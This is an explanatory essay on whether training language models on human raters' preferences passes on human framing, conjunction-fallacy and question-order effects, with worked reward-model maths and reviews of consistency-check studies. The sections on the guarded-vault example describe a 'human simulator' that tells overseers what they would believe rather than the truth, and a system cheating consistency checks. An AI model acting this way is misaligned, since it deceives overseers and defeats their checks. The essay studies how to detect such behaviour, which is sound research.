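# Whether imitating human raters makes a model inherit human framing effects

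## Human framing effects and the two things a model could learn from raters

A framing effect is a change in people's judgement caused by a change in wording alone, while the situation described stays the same. Psychologists have documented such effects since the 1970s, along with related effects of question order and of the amount of detail in a story. Companies that build large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) pay or ask people, called raters, to judge a model's outputs, and then adjust the model so that its outputs earn better judgements. If raters' judgements shift with wording, a model that learned from them might shift as well. Whether that happens, and what it would reveal about the model, depends on the details of the human effects and on how training uses raters' judgements.

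### The disease problem

The best-known framing experiment appears in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia answered short questionnaires. One version asked 152 students to suppose that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first program.

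Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes restated as deaths. Under the sure program 400 people would die, and under the gamble there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure program.

With 600 people at risk, saving 200 and losing 400 are the same outcome, and the two gambles are also equivalent. The sure program and the gamble leave the same number of survivors on average, so a careful person could prefer either one. Preferring the sure program under one description and the gamble under the other is hard to defend. Each student saw only one wording, so the contradiction is between the groups' choices rather than within any one student's. Tversky and Kahneman observed the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

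Their explanation is prospect theory, a mathematical description of how people choose under risk. In it, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The value function v flattens out in both directions, so the first 200 lives saved count for more than a third of what 600 lives saved would count for:

v(200) > ⅓ · v(600)

That favors the sure program. Among losses, the same flattening makes 400 certain deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600 deaths, which favors the gamble. The theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight. People underweight moderate and high probabilities, which again favors the sure program among gains and the gamble among losses. The wording matters because it moves the reference point. If v and the weights were straight lines, the wording would make no difference.

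A second experiment in the same paper makes it hard to explain the students' answers as unusual tastes. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices side by side: a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most common pair, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the sure loss, a pair only 3% chose, give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better by $10 whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one. People chose the worse pair because they failed to notice it was worse when the choices were presented separately. A version of the problem with real payoffs produced a similar pattern.

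The 50-percentage-point swing in the disease problem is large compared with later results. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis pooled 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants and found a small to moderate average gain-loss effect, with wide differences between experimental designs. The Many Labs project (2014) gave the same set of classic problems to 36 samples of participants and reproduced the disease problem effect at roughly half its original size. The effect is real, but a 50-point swing in a model would be larger than people usually show.

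### The Linda problem

A different kind of inconsistency concerns probability. The conjunction rule states that two things together cannot be more probable than either of them alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

"A and B" can't be more probable than B alone, because every case in which both are true is also a case in which B is true. This holds whether or not A and B are related. Judging "A and B" more probable than B alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

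Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested the rule with a character sketch. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The experimenters asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the longer description. Swapping the order of the two options made no difference.

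The proposed explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda's description fits a feminist but not a bank teller, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the statement resemble her more, even though it lowers the probability. In a related task, students ranked eight statements about Linda by probability, and a separate group ranked them by how closely she resembled the typical member of each class. The average rankings were almost the same (correlation 0.98).

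An obvious objection is that the students read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". On that reading their answer breaks no rule. Tversky and Kahneman took the objection seriously and tried a run of variations, which they themselves describe as increasingly desperate:

- They had 119 new students rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, where the narrower reading has less pull. The feminist bank teller still got the higher rating from 82%.
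- They changed the plain option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The fallacy fell to 57% of 75 students.
- They asked 60 students which statement they would bet on for a $10 prize, and 56% bet on the conjunction.
- They gave the rating version to 64 graduate students with several statistics courses behind them. In that group 36% committed the fallacy.

So the misreading explains at most part of the original 85%. The size of the effect still depends heavily on the format, and asking about counts of people instead of probabilities greatly reduces the fallacy. Other psychologists have continued to argue that "probable" in ordinary speech does not mean what it means in a textbook. Expertise in the subject did not prevent the error. When physicians ranked the likely symptoms of a described patient, they placed an unlikely symptom paired with a likely one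 above the unlikely symptom alone in 91% of cases on average. Nearly all of the physicians who were asked confirmed that they had not taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one.

The physicians are relevant here because AI developers sometimes hire experts as raters. Training in statistics would reduce this error in their judgements, but a medical degree alone would not prevent it.

### Question order in opinion polls

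An order effect is a change of judgement that comes from the order in which questions or options appear. In September 1997 the Gallup organization asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton, then president, and Al Gore, his vice-president, were honest and trustworthy. Half heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives the results from a 2002 review by the pollster David Moore. When each man's question came first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 68% for Gore. When it came second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the gap between the two men shrank from 18 points to 3.

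If answering a question about Gore did not affect people's opinion of Clinton, the share who call Clinton honest would be the same in both halves of the sample, since it is the sum of those who say yes to both men and those who say yes only to Clinton. The 7-point difference means that the first answer altered the second. Wang and Busemeyer model this with mathematics from quantum theory, in which a person's belief is a vector, each answer projects the vector onto a new direction, and the result generally depends on the order of the projections. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* does not dispute the effect, but it does dispute whether the conventional form of that theory can also account for other properties of human answers. Moore's review covered four pairs of questions, with about 500 respondents for each order, and the differences were too large to attribute to chance.

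Other order effects are larger, and some have persisted for decades. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) reviewed several in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* and retested two of them with 25,640 people in 12 countries.

| Question (United States) | Yes, when it came first | Yes, when it came second | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Clinton honest? (1997) | 50% | 57% | Wang and Busemeyer |
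| Is Gore honest? (1997) | 68% | 60% | Wang and Busemeyer |
| May Communist reporters work in the US? (1948) | 37% | 73% | Stark and colleagues |
| May businesses give money to campaigns? (1947) | 13.3% | 23.6% | Stark and colleagues |
| May unions give money to campaigns? (1947) | 23.2% | 16.3% | Stark and colleagues |
| Should abortion be legal for a married woman who wants no more children? (1979) | 60.7% | 48.1% | Stark and colleagues |

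More people supported admitting Communist reporters after being asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. A plausible cause is a norm of even-handedness, by which people who grant something to one side feel they owe it to the other. The campaign questions, about businesses and unions, seem to work the same way. Stark and colleagues reasoned that such an effect requires people to accept the norm, favor one side to begin with, and not think of the norm until the second question prompts them. They found the effect in countries where people favored one side. In their new American sample, the shifts were between five and six points in each direction, smaller than in 1947.

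By contrast, support on the abortion question drops when that question follows one about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious birth defect, while the reverse order has no effect. The repeat found a drop of about 10 points in one American sample, more than 20 in both German samples, and none in Japan. The drop also appeared in some countries where it should not have under the proposed explanation, so the cause remains uncertain. More schooling did not weaken either effect.

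Order effects are less clearly errors than the Linda answer is. An earlier question can remind a person of a principle she holds, and her second answer may then be the more considered one. Human inconsistencies are useful as a test because researchers know their directions, their rough sizes and the conditions under which they appear or disappear.

### How raters' judgements become a reward model

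Developers train a language model in several stages before releasing it to the public. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, most of it by people. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow requests. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. They then use raters' judgements of the model's own outputs to train it again, which is called preference training. The most familiar form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

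In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a number (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to do what earned a high number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares engineers who use this method with economists, and observes that the engineers typically take the objective as given and work on how to reach it. The objective is easy to write down in chess, but nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question about grief or tax law, so developers estimate one from people's judgments.

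The usual method is to show a rater one prompt and two responses and to ask which response is better. From many thousands of such comparisons the developers train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, then

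P(rater prefers response 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

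Suppose raters compare a response recommending the sure program in the disease problem with one recommending the gamble, and they choose as the students did in 1981. In the gain wording, 72% prefer the sure program, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.72/0.28), or about 0.94, in its favor. In the loss wording, 22% prefer it, so the difference is ln(0.22/0.78), or about −1.27. A reward model that fitted both sets of choices perfectly would rank the same two programs in opposite orders. The formula allows this because the two wordings are different prompts and it has no term linking their scores, nor does it have one for whether the rater was right.

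Once the reward model exists, it replaces the raters for most of the remaining work. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and fit the language model to the comparisons directly, often using the same formula. In either case, the language model learns, directly or indirectly, from what people preferred when they saw a particular wording.

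### Approval predictors and goodness trackers

Developers want raters' approval only as evidence that a response is true, useful or wise. A model could learn to follow either the approval or those qualities. An approval predictor is a model whose outputs or scores follow what raters would approve of, even where the raters are wrong. A goodness tracker's outputs or scores follow what is actually good or true, including where raters would disagree. Both terms describe behavior, whatever the network does internally. A real model could be a mixture, following the facts in arithmetic and the raters in matters of tone.

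On the Linda problem, an approval predictor trained on people like the 142 undergraduates would favor the feminist bank teller, but a goodness tracker would not. The disease problem may have no single correct choice, so a goodness tracker could recommend either program, but it would have to recommend the same one under both wordings.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, described a closely related pair in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The report's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system can predict in detail what will happen in the vault, and its developers train an additional part to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. For training they use cases in which people look at the camera footage and give the answer. Two quite different procedures would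 pass this training:

- A direct translator takes what the system itself has worked out about the vault and puts it into terms that people understand.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and gives that as its answer.

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe, because a person watching the footage would think so.

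Let t(x) be the true answer in situation x and h(x) the answer a person would give. The direct translator outputs t(x), the human simulator outputs h(x), and training compares each output with the person's label, which is h(x). Where the person judges correctly, t(x) and h(x) are equal, so both procedures match the label and training changes neither. Adding more examples of this kind would not help. Removing the examples in which people made mistakes would not help either, because the two procedures agree on all the examples that remain. Leaving the mistakes in is worse, because the direct translator is penalized on those examples and the human simulator is not. If all the labels are correct, which procedure emerges depends on other factors, such as which is simpler for a network to represent. The report does not settle this, and the answer may well differ between systems.

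Someone watching the vault footage may reason perfectly well and still be wrong because the evidence is misleading, whereas a student in the psychologists' Linda experiment has all the necessary information but reasons incorrectly. A simulator of an ideal reasoner who sees only what humans see would be fooled by the footage but get the Linda problem right, while a simulator of how people actually judge would get both wrong. The raters' recorded choices reflect how people actually judge, but a network trained on those choices won't necessarily copy every mistake.

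To catch a human simulator in the vault, an examiner needs a case where she knows the truth and the raters would not, and such cases become scarce as systems take on work that nobody can check. Framing effects look easier to use, because psychologists have already documented many of the errors in people's judgement, and an examiner can see that two answers conflict without knowing which is correct. If an approval predictor reproduces its raters' inconsistencies and a goodness tracker does not, an examiner might be able to tell the two apart by testing for those inconsistencies.

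## The case that a model trained on approval inherits its raters' inconsistencies

The argument that people's inconsistencies could expose an approval predictor has four steps:

1. How good or true an answer is depends on the situation, whatever words describe it.
2. Raters' approval depends on the words as well.
3. A model whose outputs follow approval closely must therefore change its answer when the wording changes, and in the same direction as the raters.
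4. A model whose outputs follow what is good or true must give the same answer under both wordings.

If this is right, a model that predicts approval would shift its answers in the same direction humans do when a question is reframed, whereas a model that tracks goodness would not. To look for this shift, an examiner compares the model's answers to different framings of the same question, then compares any difference with the known direction of the human effect.

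### What the argument needs

The first step is easy to accept for the disease problem. It is harder to accept for question order, because an earlier question can give someone a good reason to answer the next one differently. The two statements about Linda differ in meaning, so in that case anything that tracks goodness has to follow the conjunction rule.

The evidence that people's judgements depend on wording comes mostly from students and poll respondents, not paid raters. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) predicts that when people answer questions to train an AI system, different ways of asking will interact differently with their biases. It also says that asking people directly which of two options they prefer may be less accurate than asking them in light of an argument. Raters who compare two responses are usually asked the direct question.

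The argument that a model inherits its raters' inconsistencies depends on how closely it matches their choices. Let d be the difference between raters' choices under the two wordings, in percentage points, and suppose the model's rate of recommending the sure program is within e points of the raters' rate under each wording. The model's rate then shifts by at least d − 2e between wordings. A goodness tracker that stays within e points of one fixed rate can shift by at most 2e. The size of the shift therefore distinguishes the two kinds of model as long as e is less than a quarter of d. That limit is 12.5 points for the 50-point swing of 1981, but only about 6 points for a 25-point swing, which is closer to later results.

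Training favors a reward model that closely fits its raters' choices. Suppose the model learns from equal numbers of comparisons under each wording, and the raters choose as the students did. If it must rank the two programs the same way under both wordings, it can match at most 53% of the raters' choices, by always ranking the gamble first. If it reverses its ranking with the wording, it matches 75%. Developers usually minimize the log loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the option the rater chose. The best reward model that ignores the wording has a loss of 0.69, about the same as giving each option a probability of 0.5, while one that uses the wording can reach 0.56.

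Random mistakes would offer no such advantage, because nothing in the prompt predicts them. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, makes the same point about predictable errors in training data. He adds that a model that already has to predict people can reuse that ability to give the answers they would give, while an honest model may need to develop a new ability to express its conclusions in ordinary language. This applies particularly to language models, since pretraining is largely predicting what people write. Christiano was reasonably optimistic that some training method could avoid both problems, but he did not think he had found one.

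### How optimization turns a majority into a rule

In the disease problem, the sure program scores about 0.94 higher than the gamble in the gain wording and about 1.27 lower in the loss wording. A language model trained only to maximize the score would therefore always recommend the sure program in the gain wording and never in the loss wording. It would never recommend the gamble in the gain wording, even though 28% of the students preferred it. The change in wording shifted the students' choices by 50 percentage points, but it would shift the model's by 100.

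In practice, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this stage of training. With the standard form of penalty, and a starting model that recommends each program half the time, the model that does best in training recommends the sure program with probability

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/β))

where Δ is the score difference and β is the strength of the penalty.

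| Penalty strength β | Recommends the sure program, gain wording | Recommends the sure program, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 35% |
| 1 | 72% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 1% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

When β is 1, the model reproduces the raters' proportions exactly. A lower β weakens the penalty and exaggerates the framing effect, while a higher β shrinks it. A model can therefore inherit the direction of a human framing effect but not its size, so a much larger effect in the model than in people would not be evidence against inheritance.

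The reversal also requires the majority of raters to switch their preference between wordings. If 72% of raters preferred the sure program in one wording and 55% in the other, a model that only maximized the score would recommend the sure program both times. The framing effect would disappear from its recommendations, but an examiner with access to the reward model could still see it in the scores, where the sure program would lead by 0.94 in the first wording and 0.20 in the second. A model can inherit the error in the Linda problem without such a switch. If 85% of raters preferred the response that commits the conjunction fallacy, a model that maximized the score would commit it every time.

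### The argument in research on honest answers

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the report with the guarded vault, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) came close to stating the signature argument. They proposed running the system on many inputs and looking for patterns across its answers, even when each answer looks reasonable by itself. In their example, two situations have nearly identical actions and camera footage, but tampering is obvious in only one. If the system reports tampering only where a person could see it, it may be a human simulator. They also suggested looking for patterns that make more sense if the system answers from a different model of the world than the one it uses for prediction.

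The vault example is about missing evidence, not wording, but both tests rely on finding two cases that people would answer differently even though the answer should be the same.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to the vault problem, include the reverse of a framing test. It compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera so that the footage looks the same. A human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, because a person would see the same thing, while a direct translator's answers should differ. The examiner has to know, or arrange, what really happened to the diamond, whereas in a framing test she only has to know that the two wordings are equivalent.

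Christiano and colleagues also described how their own proposal could fail. When training penalizes inconsistency, a system can do well by giving answers that look consistent under every check people can apply. They suspected that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone could determine the truth. Cheating could take a lot of computation, because the system would have to consider many other inputs on which it might be checked. They left open whether some check would make honest answers take less computation than cheating, and called their argument against the proposal far from watertight.

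### Finding errors without knowing the answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed a general way to find a model's mistakes when nobody can say what the correct answers are. A consistency rule in their framework consists of a relation P between inputs, which people can verify, and a relation Q that must then hold between the correct answers. A model f obeys the rule if, for all inputs,

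P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For example, a team has to survive the group stage to win the World Cup. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament must therefore give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

A single violation proves that the model has made an error. Whenever the inputs satisfy P, the correct answers satisfy Q. If the model's answers do not satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the examiner can't tell which. Proving that a model has no violations is much harder, and infeasible for most rules.

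The gain-loss and Linda problems both fit this framework. For gain-loss framing, P is that two prompts describe the same situation, and Q is that the answers agree. For Linda, P is that one description adds a condition to the other, and Q is that the longer description is not rated more probable. Because the two programs in the disease problem might be equally good, a single switch between them does not prove that the wording affected the model's choice. But if the choice keeps changing with the wording, the model is responding to something that should not matter.

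#### Chess positions

Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where programs play far better than people. Anyone can see who won a game, but no person can reliably say whether a top program has evaluated a particular position correctly. They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), using four rules:

- If a player has only one legal move, making that move should not change the evaluation.
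- If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board should not change it.
- If White and Black exchange positions, the evaluation for the player to move should stay the same.
- If a player makes the move that the program recommends as best, the evaluation should stay about the same.

The table gives the share of positions in which Leela's two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

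| Rule | Positions tested | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large violations were rare, but some were extreme. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to zero. Giving Leela eight times as much search cut the number of violations by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A method designed to find violations found up to nine times more of the serious ones than random sampling did. Stockfish, another leading chess program, also violated all the rules.

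A chess player who commented on the blog post *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks* doubted that Leela was superhuman with the limited search the experiments allowed. One of the researchers replied with a rough estimate that Leela would be rated about 3000 with a quarter of the search used in the main tests. No human player has reached that rating. The commenter then agreed that Leela was almost certainly superhuman at those settings.

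The chess engine Leela learned by playing against itself. No rater judged its evaluations, so its inconsistencies cannot have come from raters. Inconsistency alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is predicting approval.

#### Forecasts

Fluri and colleagues put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to one, and whether a reworded question got the same forecast. They also tested whether forecasts of quantities that can only move one way, such as the men's 100-meter world record, ever moved the other way from one year to the next, and whether forecasts obeyed Bayes' rule, P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A). They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong. For reworded questions, a strong violation means that two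 forecasts of the same event were more than 20 percentage points apart.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded questions | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rewording test is the closest of these to a framing experiment. One pair of questions asked whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports would "fall below" or "drop under" 50% by 2035. Because a model's answers can vary randomly even when the wording stays the same, the researchers also asked the models identical questions four times. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations. But psychologists have not established whether "drop under" makes people more or less confident than "fall below", so the test can't show whether the models'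 answers shift in the same direction as people's.

#### Legal decisions

The legal experiments used the real criminal records of 1,560 suspects, collected by the news organization ProPublica. Fluri and colleagues made ten altered versions of each record, all clearly better or clearly worse than the original, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. Fluri and colleagues thought the rate was low because the records contained only a few facts, so a simple and mostly consistent rule could cover them.

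They also tested a smaller language model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions. The effect has a clear direction, though nothing suggests that people share it.

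### Consistency and accuracy in later forecasting tests

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the forecasting tests to ten rules and measured all violations on one scale. They treated a model's probabilities as prices at which anyone may bet, and defined the size of a violation as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee whatever happened. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, that profit is

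−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

The inconsistency score is zero when the probabilities p and q add up to one. It is about 0.01 when they are 50% and 60%, and Paleka and colleagues counted any score at or above that level as a failure. By this strict standard, o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step before answering, failed on more than half of the reworded questions.

Paleka and colleagues also checked whether inconsistent models were less accurate, using events whose outcomes were already known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. Across models, the combined violation measure correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. For rewording violations alone, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.13. They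 noted that part of the relationship arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

A serious rival to the signature argument is that a model may change its answers with the wording because it is bad at the task, without having learned anything about what raters approve of. In the blog post, the consistency-check researchers similarly said that GPT-4's failures almost certainly came from its picture of the world and its reasoning, not from hidden goals that made it lie. They expected inconsistency to become rarer in more capable systems, and a better sign of lying when it did occur. It could likewise become a better sign of approval prediction, because incompetence is a less plausible explanation when a capable model makes an elementary error.

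Passing consistency checks doesn't show that a model is accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question, for example, never changes its answer with the wording. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers until they conflicted less. This made the forecaster more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy.

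### From an error to its source

A consistency check shows that a model has made an error. The signature argument concerns where the error came from, so it also requires people's answers to the same questions. Let f(x₁) and f(x₂) be the model's answers under two equivalent wordings, and h(x₁) and h(x₂) the average human answers. A consistency check tests whether f(x₁) and f(x₂) differ. The signature test also checks whether f(x₁) − f(x₂) has the same sign as h(x₁) − h(x₂).

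The comparison can also be evidence against inheritance. People presumably do not favor bail more when a suspect has committed an additional crime, so approval prediction does not explain the bail errors well. It would better explain a model that chose the sure program when the outcomes were described as lives saved and the gamble when they were described as deaths.

If rewording a problem shifted a model's answer in a random direction, the shift would match the human one half the time. Across ten unrelated problems, all ten shifts would match only about once in a thousand attempts. Ten matches out of ten would therefore make random sensitivity to wording an unlikely explanation, but the model could still have learned the same tendencies from human writing in pretraining, before any rater judged its outputs.

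## The case that training on approval filters many of these effects out

The signature argument assumes that raters' inconsistencies reach the model, but several features of training could prevent that. Raters usually compare finished responses instead of writing their own, developers can shuffle what raters see, and one reward model has to fit the judgements of many people. Each feature removes some kinds of error but not others. Much of this case rests on calculations with the Bradley-Terry formula rather than experiments on trained models, so it holds only as far as raters behave as the formula assumes.

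### Shifts that cancel out

Suppose a prompt describes an operation by its death rate instead of its survival rate, and the gloomier wording makes raters think a little worse of every response. Let c be the change in score. A rater who compares two responses to this prompt applies the same change to both, so the difference is

(r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂

The rater is as likely to prefer response 1 as she would be under the other wording. Her choices don't reflect the shift, so a reward model can't learn it from them.

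Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the general result: any change in scores that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted choices as they were. It also makes no difference to the language model that training aims for. With the standard penalty, the best model gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. Adding c to every score multiplies all these quantities by e^(c/β), and that factor disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. So even if a reward model picked up a uniform shift in some other way, the next stage of training would remove it.

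Rawat gives an example about whether to keep or replace an engine. For a low-mileage engine, the true rewards are 1.0 for keeping it and −0.5 for replacing it. Inferring the rewards from the best policy gives 0.24 and −1.26, which are both 0.76 too low but still 1.5 apart. For a high-mileage engine, both inferred rewards are 0.10 too high. Preferences between actions reveal the difference between their rewards but not their overall level. A reward model scoring every response lower under one wording is therefore uninformative, and an examiner has to compare the gaps between responses.

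The disease problem does not fit this pattern. If the wording adds c + d₁ to one response's score and c + d₂ to the other's, c drops out but d₁ − d₂ remains. The sure program's lead fell from 0.94 under the gain wording to −1.27 under the loss wording, so d₁ − d₂ is about −2.2, and all of it appears in the raters' choices. The same is true of the Clinton question. If raters preferred "yes" to "no" at the rates in the Gallup poll, the lead of "yes" would be zero when the question came first and 0.28 when it followed the question about Gore. Cancellation removes the effect of wording on how much people like all the options, but the famous experiments mostly found effects on which option people like more.

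For the effect to cancel, the wording must also be in the prompt, which both responses share. Suppose two responses recommend the same program, but one says that 200 people will live and the other says that 400 will die. If raters prefer the first, only that response gets the bonus, and the reward model learns to give it. The language model would then learn to describe outcomes as gains, even if its recommendations stayed consistent.

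### Random order of responses

Raters may also favor whichever response they read first. If developers randomize the order of the two responses and leave that order out of the reward model's training data, the model can't learn this preference, because the data reflects only its average effect across both orders.

Suppose one response is better by 1 point, and reading a response first adds 0.5 to its score. The better response wins 82% of comparisons when it comes first, because its lead is then 1.5, and 62% when it comes second, because its lead is then 0.5. Over many shuffled comparisons it wins 72%, and the difference that corresponds to 72% is about 0.94. The reward model learns a slightly weaker preference for the better response and no preference for position. The same calculation gives these results for other sizes of bonus:

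| Bonus for coming first | Better response wins when first | Better response wins when second | Average | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 72% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |

When the order is shuffled, the better response wins more than half of the comparisons, however large the bonus for coming first. It leads by the true difference plus the bonus when it comes first, and trails by only the bonus minus the true difference when it comes second. Two equally good responses each win half the time, so the reward model learns no difference between them.

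The weaker learned preference matters little if the language model is then trained hard to maximize the scores. With a penalty strength of 0.25 and a starting model that gives each of two responses half the time, the trained model would give the better response about 98% of the time whether the learned difference in scores was 1.00 or 0.94.

Without shuffling, the reward model can learn the bonus as a preference for something else. If developers always showed a new model's response first and an old model's second, raters would score two equally good responses 0.5 apart, and the reward model would learn to favor whatever distinguishes the new model's writing.

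Shuffling helps only with the order of the responses. The order effects in opinion polls come from the order of the questions, which in a conversation with a chatbot would be part of the prompt. The reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn that "yes" gets higher ratings after one question than after another.

### Approving an answer and giving one

Instruction tuning may use answers that people wrote, but in preference training people only judge answers that the model wrote. Someone who would say that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller might still approve a response that gives the opposite answer and points out that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If most raters reacted this way, a model that predicted their approval perfectly would get the Linda problem right. Someone testing for inherited errors would then mistake a model that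 predicts approval for one that tracks whether an answer is good.

A model trained on comparisons has to find the answer a person likes best once she has seen it, which can differ from the answer she would give herself. The guarded vault example doesn't have this gap, because its training labels are people's own answers.

How often the answers people give differ from the answers they approve of depends on whether they accept a correct answer when someone explains it. Stanovich and West (1999) studied a related idea, the understanding/acceptance principle, which holds that the better people understand a rule of reasoning, the more likely they are to accept it. The principle could explain several of the gaps they examined between how people reason and how textbooks say they should, but not some others, particularly in certain problems about base rates. A base rate is how common something is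 before considering any evidence about the individual case, such as the share of a city's taxis that are blue when a witness says a blue taxi caused an accident. On some of these problems, neither a better understanding of the task nor a greater inclination to reflect explained people's answers.

The psychologist David Hardman was more skeptical. In *The understanding/acceptance principle* (2001), he saw little evidence that anyone could use the principle to decide between rival standards of good reasoning. The filter would fail with raters like the one in his subtitle, "I understand it, but don't accept it".

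Tversky and Kahneman came closer to a direct test in their 1983 work on the Linda problem. They asked 58 people which of two short arguments was more convincing. The first was that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller but some bank tellers are not feminists. The second was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Sixty-five percent chose the second argument.

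This is almost the task that raters perform, and most people approved the wrong answer even with a correct explanation beside it. The explanation did reduce the majority from 85% to 65%, which corresponds to a drop in the fallacy's lead from 1.73 points to 0.62. A reward model fitted to either set of choices would rank the fallacy first, but a much smaller change in the raters or the explanation would reverse the second ranking. The sample was small, so the true figure behind the 65% could be as low as about 53%. The arguments were also only a sentence long, and a chatbot can offer a longer explanation with a diagram or a count of imaginary women.

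The paired gambles in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper give more support to the idea that approval filters out framing effects, since nobody chose the worse pair when the experimenters had already added up the amounts. A response that did the addition would give the rater this easier version of the problem. Approval seems most likely to filter out an error when a response can make the right answer obvious, and less likely when the rater has to accept a principle that still feels wrong to her.

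### Judging responses together or one at a time

A rater who sees two responses together can use each one to judge the other. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people's preferences reversed depending on whether they saw the options together. In one, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbor. Of those who saw both settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor more acceptable than $500 each. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

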